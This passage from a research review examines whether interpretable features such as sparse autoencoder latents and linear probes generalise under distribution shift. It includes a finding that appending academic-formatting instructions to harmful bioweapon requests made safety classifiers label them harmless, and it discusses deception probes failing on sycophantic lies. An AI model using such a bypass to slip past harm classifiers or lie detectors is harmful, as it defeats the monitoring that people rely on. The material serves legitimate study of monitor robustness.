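Faint image patterns are in the photographs themselves, so two networks can learn them even with different starting weights and architectures, as long as they train on similar photographs and predict the same labels. Subliminal signals come from the teacher's own weights, so a student that started from different weights is unlikely to associate the same numbers with owls. A common starting model matters most for transferring these signals, although sharing training text or training on the teacher's full probabilities can partly make up for not having one.

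Readable patterns seem to transfer between models that have less in common. Robust image features remained useful when the objective changed, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a finding by Shah and colleagues (2026) that traits pass to a different model more readily through natural language than through numbers. This supports a limited version of the claim that readable features transfer better. They transfer across a wider range of differences between models, but an opaque pattern can transfer just as well when the models share what it depends on.

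It is still unclear whether readability itself helps features transfer. One test would use a pattern that people can't see but that helps a network both fill in hidden patches and name the object. If visible features survived a change of objective because they were useful for several tasks, this pattern should survive it as well as a dog's outline does.

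## Tests on new tasks and shifted data

Even within a single model, a feature can fail when the data distribution shifts. For example, a probe for dangerous requests may miss those written in a language absent from its training set. If interpretable features track real regularities in the world, such shifts should affect them less than opaque ones.

### Readable probes against dense ones

Researchers usually train a dense probe and an SAE probe on the same labelled texts, then test both on texts of a different kind. The SAE probe uses only a few latents, usually those whose average activity differs most between the two classes. Several research groups expected it to generalise better. A dense probe has thousands of weights and could fit many small incidental patterns in the training data, whereas a probe limited to a few latents, each standing for one concept, can fit fewer of them.

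Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on validation data. On ordinary test data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUC. The probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unequal or labels were wrong.

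For eight of the tasks, the researchers also built or found shifted test sets of 300 examples each. Two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three changed the language of the text. The other three, for tasks about historical figures, changed how the names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The dense probe usually generalised better than the SAE probe. With 300 examples split evenly between the classes, an AUC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so a narrow win on one dataset is weak evidence. But the SAE probes showed no sign of the overall advantage the researchers had expected.

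Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some of their training prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were innocuous, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 shifted prompts came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. The dense probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these shifted prompts. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the shifted ones.

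These experiments don't quite compare readable features with opaque ones. The researchers picked latents by their activity, so some may have no good description, while a dense probe for harmful intent has a clear name even if nobody knows which properties it combines. Sam Marks argued in a comment on the DeepMind results that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that this might be false even with a perfect dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which to keep. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against SAEs, whether the cause is a poor dictionary or that the model doesn't use harmful intent as a concept.

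The disagreement is partly about why the readable probes fail. There are at least three possible causes, and each has a different sign:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The feature is bad for the task | The latent still detects its property, but the property no longer predicts the label |
| The description fits only the examples seen | The latent stays inactive on new examples that match its description |
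| The dictionary is bad | A probe on the raw activations still works, but one on the SAE's reconstruction of them does not |

### Properties that stop predicting the label

Some easily interpreted latents predict the label only because of how the dataset was assembled. In an early version of the DeepMind dataset, one of the best latents for detecting harmful intent responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Both latents would fail if the formatting changed, even if researchers understood exactly what they responded to.

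Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether removing spurious latents would help on three of the shifted tasks where SAE probes had done badly. For each task, one language model described the eight latents that differed most between the classes, and a second ranked them by relevance, placing those that looked spurious last. For detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for materials used in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on logical entailment, but apparently lowered it by 0.077 on the third task, recognising politicians. (The paper prints "increases" for the third task, but concludes that it needs all eight latents.) The drop from familiar to shifted data was much larger than either gain, so spurious latents explain only a small part of the failure.

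Even so, readable latents help people find such problems. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), a preliminary report from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests related to bioweapons. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. The researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful requests, and both the SAE classifier and the dense one labelled almost all of the 900 results harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the dense classifier's largest weights worked far less well as an attack. The dense classifier had evidently learned the same false clue, but the latents made it easier to discover.

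This also complicates the comparison at DeepMind. The researchers used latents to find the false clues and removed those clues from the data before comparing the probes, so the dense probe benefited too. Smith and colleagues think the dense probe would probably have generalised less well without this step. Kantamneni and colleagues note that people can find some of these clues without an SAE, by running a dense probe over ordinary text and looking at where it scores highest.

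A readable latent can also be less sensitive to mistakes in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences and compared it with probes trained on a standard set of grammar judgments. About a quarter of the labels they checked differed from the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than the dense probe did. Across all the checked sentences, the two matched the vote about equally often, so the latent was presumably worse on the rest.

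### Descriptions that fit only the examples seen

The latent for living rooms failed for a different reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it separated English texts with an AUC of 0.99 but their French translations with an AUC of only 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on each of them than on English, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" described its behaviour on English text well, but the description "the English phrase *living room*" would have predicted the failure.

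An ordinary detection score is unlikely to reveal this. The scoring model is usually given texts from the same collection as the describing model, and if nearly all of them are English, both descriptions get about the same score. Testing on data chosen to distinguish between rival descriptions would be more informative. Some descriptions are wrong even on familiar data. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone selecting latents by their descriptions would probably have discarded it.

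Selecting latents by their performance on one dataset carries a similar risk. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable. They used 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, then tried the best latents on four other datasets. One contained equations, some with an undefined variable. Another contained questions about the age of a named celebrity or unknown person.

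On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and dense probes about 90%. Neither was consistently better on the other datasets. Some latents matched the dense probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, and a few did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. Both did well on equations, but the latents failed on yes/no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

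The dense probes were unreliable too. Their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot when the researchers refitted them on resampled training data, even though probes from different runs pointed in similar directions. A small change in a probe's direction may have little effect on data like the training set but a large effect on data whose activations vary in other ways. Training on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD made most of the results considerably worse. The unanswerable yes/no questions were made by pairing a question with the wrong passage, so they represented only one kind of unanswerability.

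Heindrich and colleagues also found that the dictionary contained good latents for several of the other datasets, but searching on SQuAD had missed them. With about 131,000 latents to choose from, a few may look good on any one dataset by luck. Still, the result suggests that how people choose latents can be as much of a problem as the latents themselves. Good performance on SQuAD alone doesn't show whether a latent represents answerability or a narrower property of reading tests.

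### What the dictionary leaves out

Smith and colleagues tested the dictionary separately from the choice of latents by training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which let the probe use everything the SAE had kept. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but more on shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the drop on shifted prompts to 0.039. For probes that use only a few latents, this extra training closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

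Another defect is feature absorption, in which a specific latent encodes information that a general latent should encode. Suppose one latent responds to words that start with S and another to the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but an SAE trained to keep few latents active can activate only the "short" latent by having it also encode the first letter. The general latent then fails to activate on "short", so its description is wrong for the words that have their own latents.

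Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in the training text with "...". The SAE then trains on the language model's activations for the altered text. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE gains less by merging their features. In the sparsest SAEs, with about 20 active latents per token, a score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B.

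Masking also raised the average AUC on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets by 1.48 points for Pythia and 2.4 points for Gemma. This narrowed the gap to probes on raw activations, which remained ahead in both models. The gains are small, and with only 300 examples per dataset, some of them could be noise. Still, they suggest that part of the failure comes from how people train dictionaries rather than from readable features themselves. Narayanaswamy and colleagues had not yet scored the latents' descriptions, however, so nobody knows whether masking made the latents more readable.

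### New combinations of familiar features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for failures on new data. Under superposition, each activation is a compressed mixture, $y = Wz$, where $z$ holds the features' strengths and $W$ holds their directions. A label that depends linearly on $z$ may depend nonlinearly on $y$. The problem can stay hidden until new data combines features that never occurred together in training.

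The three directions 120 degrees apart from the first SAE example are enough to show this. Let strengths range from 0 to 1, with exactly two features present at once. The label is positive when feature 1 has a strength above 0.5. In training, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. Consider a probe that computes

$$s = y_1 + 0.58\,y_2$$

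and answers "positive" if $s$ is above 0.5. Substituting the three directions gives its score for each pair:

| Features present | Probe's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $z_1$ | Always |
| 2 and 3 | $-z_3$ | Always |
| 1 and 3 (new) | $z_1 - z_3$ | Often not |

The probe classifies all the training data correctly. But when feature 1 has a strength of 0.9 and feature 3 a strength of 0.6, the activation is $(0.6, -0.52)$ and the score is 0.3, so the probe wrongly classifies it as negative. If the strengths vary uniformly, the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases in this new combination. No linear probe could classify all three pairs of features correctly, because the true boundary between positive and negative activations bends at the point $(0.5, 0)$.

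An SAE encoder can fail in the same way. If the encoder for latent 1 has learned $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 + 0.58\,y_2)$, it gives feature 1 a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.9, even if all the dictionary's directions are correct. But one can still recover the correct strengths from the activation by solving for them separately for each input instead of using a fixed encoder. If the directions are known, at most two features are present, and strengths can't be negative, the only solution for $(0.6, -0.52)$ is 0.9 and 0.6.

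Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how much this could matter in a large model with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Solving for each input needs around 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs around 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000. The estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

They then tested the explanation on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, withholding some combinations from training. Solving for the features afresh with the true directions gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size. Using the directions an SAE had learned barely improved on the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were badly wrong. In these experiments, unlike in the small example, the dictionary of directions was a bigger problem than the encoder. With up to 500 features, a slower, classical method of learning the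 dictionary beat linear probes on new combinations, 92% to 83%, but with more features it did worse than the probes.

This supports the idea that readable features could generalise well if people could find them accurately. But the label in these experiments depended on a single feature by design, and harmful intent may not correspond to a single feature. On real activations, the researchers could test only familiar kinds of text, since no public dataset holds out known combinations of concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method scored 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and SAE probes 94.6%. The explanation also predicts that dense probes should fail on new combinations, but DeepMind's dense probe was nearly perfect even when tested with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which suggests that this isn't always a serious problem in practice.

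### Other languages and images

The most encouraging evidence comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested their bioweapons classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense one 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. On human-written prompts, the dense classifier did slightly better.

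Two aspects of the study may have favoured the latents. First, the dictionary's training text included a lot of biology, which probably gave it finer latents for this subject. Second, the classifiers that did best on the synthetic prompts used each latent's highest value in the prompt. The dense classifier did the same with each number in the activation vector, which makes less sense because those numbers don't represent separate properties. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using highest values beat a dense probe on the last token in 19.6% of datasets. When they added a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They didn't rerun Anthropic's test, so it isn't clear how much of the gap in that test would remain with such a probe.

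In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge, and many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. Images differ from English text much more than a French translation does, so these latents generalised far beyond their training data.

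The language model can process images, though, and had presumably learned to represent a bridge similarly in pictures and text, so the dictionary only had to find a direction that already represented both. The researchers also chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret. For those examples, they set out to show that the concept is present when the latent is active, and that changing the latent has a related effect on behaviour. Neither establishes how often the latent fails to activate when the concept is present, which was the problem with the latent for living rooms. Testing whether readable latents generalise to images better than opaque ones would require a random sample of both.

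### Is there one direction for truth?

Researchers have looked especially closely at whether a truth direction found on one task works on another. Such a direction is interpretable only in a limited sense. A person chose the labels and named the direction after them, but it may also respond to anything else that correlated with the labels.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among three sets of general knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between these and sets on biology or mathematics. Neither training on six sets nor combining the probe directions for those six produced a probe that worked well on the seventh. A more flexible classifier that could switch between 16 small networks did no better.

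The word "orthogonal" somewhat overstates the result. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of around 0.01. Many of the probes may therefore share something, though too little for reliable transfer. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues found a clearer separation in two small models, where directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions had similarities below 0.15. A direction fitted on the science questions helped with related school subjects but not with misconceptions. In their work on mapping, however, correctness directions usually carried over well between models when the map had suitable data. Correctness therefore seems to transfer more easily between models than between tasks.

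*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can have both general and task-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one task finds a mixture of them. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they were barely better than chance (AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them.

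Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, which may explain why their result seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues' findings. Azizian and colleagues also found that training on all seven sets together worked nearly as well as training on each separately. The failures came when they left the target task out of training. A general direction may exist, but people may not find it without data from the tasks they care about.

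To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary in the test data. Take $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. The new measure gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes disagree only along an axis where activations hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

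That near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that domain and is almost always right, any probe that correlates with it must do well too. Calculating the measure also requires a good probe for the new domain, so people can't use it to predict a failure before they have labels there.

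The general direction was also less useful for changing behaviour. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions, most task-specific directions increased its preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it. The effects were small, and directions fitted on facts may have had an advantage on factual questions. But the result fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for steering.

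### Probes for deception

A perfect transfer score can be misleading if the training and test data share a superficial clue. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUC of 1.0, but cautions that the probe may have detected the template used to produce the lies in all three subjects. A stricter test would use lies produced in a different way from those in the training data.

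*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception, which differed mainly in their training data. That data determined how well a probe could separate the intended concept from correlated ones. For instance, a probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle with conversations.

Sometimes the training data can't separate the concepts. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it gives, so a probe could learn to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where the model's role determined whether it should lie, and found that they did not consistently rank the model's lies. Ying and colleagues separated the concepts by asking a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the user's request and counted as lies. A probe trained on these labels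 scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, probably because it had learned from the labels to treat falsehood as honesty. In both cases, the label "truth" or "honesty" described the probe's direction well on the training data but not on other data.

More varied training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a new kind of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On one of its seven datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes restricting probes to directions that distinguish the characters a model can play. The resulting monitor uses the difference between eight deceptive personas and seven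 honest ones, so people can read its coordinates. However, its original tests did not include the hazardous-knowledge dataset.

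## Experiments that change interpretability and measure the effect

The tests on shifted data compared features that differed in ways other than readability, and researchers can correct only for the differences they think of and can measure. They can avoid part of this problem by making a network's features more or less readable, keeping the data and architecture the same, and checking whether this changes how well the features transfer.

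Such experiments can test whether readable features generalise better even if nobody reads them, or whether people who can read features can discard the ones that will fail. Suppose a classifier relies on 100 readable features and 100 opaque ones, and half of each kind stop predicting the label on new data. Readable features then generalise no better than opaque ones. But if a person can tell with 90% accuracy which readable features will fail, and discards those, they keep 45 that work and 5 that don't. 90% of the remaining readable features work, compared with 50% of the opaque ones.

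### Training for and against selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed how strongly the neurons of image classifiers specialise in one class. Researchers had often used such specialised neurons to explain networks, and had tested their importance by deleting them from trained networks. These tests gave conflicting results. Deleting one neuron does little harm if others carry the same information, even when that information is essential. If deletion does cause harm, it shows only that the trained network relies on the neuron, not that the network needed to learn specialised neurons.

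Leavitt and Morcos instead made selectivity part of the training objective. They defined a neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} ,$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The training loss was

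$$L = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI} ,$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity across the network. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it.

A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with about the same accuracy as normal training. Rewarding selectivity harmed accuracy much more than penalizing it. Even the smallest reward reduced accuracy significantly, and a large one reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, removing about 95% of a smaller network's selectivity lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

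The penalty might only shift selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty made these less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum selectivity hardly changed. Those layers may therefore still have had directions that respond mainly to one class, which an SAE or a probe could find.

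In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the same researchers found that penalising selectivity raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on naturally degraded images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 kinds of degradation. But more selective networks were more robust to tiny changes designed to mislead them. Selectivity made no difference on unaltered photographs chosen because models misclassify them.

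Class selectivity is a poor measure of interpretability. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found are easy to describe, but curves occur in photographs of almost everything, so their selectivity should be low. Conversely, a neuron could respond to only one class because of a pattern too faint for people to see. Rewarding selectivity might also do harm unrelated to readability, by making neurons that detect widely useful edges and textures respond to only one class. If this harm occurs mainly in early layers, it can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they changed only the last three layers.

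They also didn't ask people to interpret the neurons. Their experiments are good evidence that a network can perform well without neurons devoted to single classes, but they don't show what would happen if its features became harder to describe.

### Robust training and transfer to new tasks

Leavitt and Morcos also found that training a network to withstand worst-case changes makes its neurons more selective. Another effect of such training is more relevant to readability. An image adjusted to activate a robust network's feature as strongly as possible often resembles something recognisable, while an image made this way for an ordinary network tends to look like noise without further constraints. One proposed reason is that robust training forces the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so its features become more like the ones people use.

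Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested whether these features are also more useful for other tasks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images $x$ with labels $y$. Robust training minimises the loss after the worst change $\delta$ of limited size:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big] .$$

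The researchers trained networks on ImageNet in both ways and transferred them to 12 other image datasets. They tested transfer by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its last-layer activations, and separately by retraining the whole network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets and the average over all 12.

| New dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
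|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Average of 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

The robust networks transferred better even though they were less accurate on the original task. For one architecture, strong robust training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. But among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

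Much of the average gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets. Without them, the advantage of the frozen robust networks falls from about five points to 2.7. CIFAR images are tiny, so they show only coarse patterns when enlarged to ImageNet size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the level of robustness affected transfer to the other datasets almost exactly as it affected transfer to CIFAR. At the original resolution, networks with only slight robustness had worked best for most of those datasets. Robust networks may therefore transfer well partly because they rely on coarse patterns, which matter most when fine detail is missing.

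*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) independently reached a similar result and attributed it to a preference for shapes and coarse patterns over textures. A preference for shape can't be the whole cause, because networks that Salman and colleagues trained on images with altered textures transferred worse than the robust ones on every dataset they compared. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) argues that robust training reduces the information a network keeps about its input, which makes the features less specialised for the original task and more useful for others. Neither explanation requires the features to be interpretable. Salman and colleagues call the cause an open problem, and they did not measure how well people could interpret the features.

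Features that don't look meaningful can also survive retraining. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that non-robust features learned on ImageNet carry over into networks retrained for other tasks and make those networks easier to mislead. Since robust and non-robust features can both carry over, robust training probably improves transfer by changing the mix of features a network learns.

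### Making a vision model more human-like

In *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared the readability of the vision transformer DINOv2 with that of a version other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments. The judgments came from NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw sets of three images and chose which ones were more alike. The newer DINOv3, which had no such training, served as a second comparison.

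Colin, Oliver and Serre trained an SAE on each model and, for each of 559 images, selected the three latents that mattered most for classifying it. Participants clicked where they expected a latent to be active, as in the study of six vision transformers. The interpretability score below is the median over all trials by 119 people, where chance is 50. ImageNet accuracy is that of a linear classifier trained on the frozen model.

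| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | Interpretability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 trained on human judgments | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

The version trained on human judgments was significantly more interpretable than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. A correlation across the six transformers that Colin and colleagues compared would have missed this effect, since agreement with the NIGHTS judgments had a nonsignificant correlation of −0.41 with the clicking score. Those models differed in many other ways, any of which could have hidden the effect of alignment.

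The gain in readability came with a loss of seven points on ImageNet. Both may have happened because the new features were active in smaller regions of the image and seemed to depend less on the surroundings. A latent that responds to a beak is easier to locate than one that responds to a bird and its background, but the background can help identify the species. Across the six transformers, the concentration of a model's activations correlated with both the clicking score (0.91) and how well people's written descriptions fitted the images (0.99), so a small active region seems to help people describe a feature as well as locate it.

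More human-like models sometimes do better on other tasks. Colin, Oliver and Serre cite *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* as evidence that aligning models with human perception made them better at estimating depth, counting objects and finding other pictures of the same object, but worse at classifying natural images. Mahner and colleagues found that similar training raised universality in eight of nine models. So making a model more human-like can make its features more readable and more universal, but its effect on new tasks varies. These studies used different models and kinds of human judgment, and none measured all three outcomes.

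The interpretability test covers only one aligned model and has no control model trained for equally long on shuffled judgments. Some of the drop in ImageNet performance could therefore come from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from greater interpretability.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Researchers can also change readability by training different dictionaries on an unchanged model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025) analyzes 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. Steering tests usefulness rather than transfer, but if readable features are closer to the ones a model really uses, steering with them should work better.

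The researchers gave each SAE two scores. For interpretability, they averaged a version of the detection score over 1,000 latents. For steering, they amplified 100 latents, one at a time, while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judging model rated whether each answer contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined these three ratings into a score from 0 to 2 that is high only if all three are high.

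The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Among the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and slightly negative, though not significantly so, in the two least sparse groups. Design and sparsity can each affect both scores, so the overall correlation doesn't show that interpretability caused better steering. When the researchers held some of these properties fixed and averaged the results, the correlation was 0.25.

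They then amplified each latent and measured how much this concentrated or spread out the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They ranked the latents by the size of this change, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model. Picking the best of several subsets probably inflates the improvement somewhat, but the method finds useful latents without anyone reading their descriptions.

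The paper reports that the correlation with interpretability disappeared after this selection (−0.07). However, this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after, but its improvement is 100% instead of 200%, so the correlation with improvement is negative. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't improve by a larger percentage after selection, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant among the most useful latents. Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would test that conclusion.

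### Letting people discard features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested the second claim, that people can use their understanding of features to remove bad ones. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Using only the biased data, the researchers tried to produce a classifier that relied on profession alone.

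Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that affect the classifier's answers. The effect of a latent with strength $a$ is the change in the loss $m$ when one sets that latent to zero. Measuring this separately for every latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the loss's slope:

$$m(a = 0) - m(a) \approx -a \times \overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}} ,$$

where the bar is an average over ten strengths between zero and $a$. If a latent has a strength of 2 and the average slope is −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6.

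This procedure found 67 latents. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

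| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
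| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, according to the link between gender and profession in the training data, so 50% means that it no longer relied on gender. SHIFT came close to 50%, and with further training it was about as accurate on profession as a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier could evidently learn about professions from the biased data once it could no longer use gender.

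The last three rows help to separate the effect of readability from that of a good dictionary. When Marks and colleagues used labelled, balanced data to choose the 55 latents that contributed most to the gender bias, accuracy on profession was the same as when people chose the latents. Human judgement therefore substituted for labels that the researchers assumed they would not have. Removing neurons worked much less well, even with those labels, presumably because the same neurons carried information about both gender and profession. SHIFT needs a dictionary that separates the two, but an algorithm with the right labels can use that separation without reading descriptions. Readability matters when no such labels exist. The researchers abandoned a version in which people chose neurons, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

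The experiment also gave human judgement some advantage, because the researchers who judged the latents had built the bias into the data and knew what to look for. The method is meant to work even when people don't know the false clue in advance, so a harder test would use judges without that knowledge. The comparisons also don't include removing 55 of the 67 latents at random, which would show how much of the improvement came from choosing well.

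SHIFT did much better than the SAE probes that underperformed dense probes on shifted data. One reason may be that SHIFT removes only selected latents from the activations, so it keeps information the dictionary failed to capture, which an SAE probe can't use. The kind of shift also matters. In SHIFT's test, most errors came from one false clue that people could recognise, while in Kantamneni and colleagues' shifted tasks, false clues explained only a small part of the failures.

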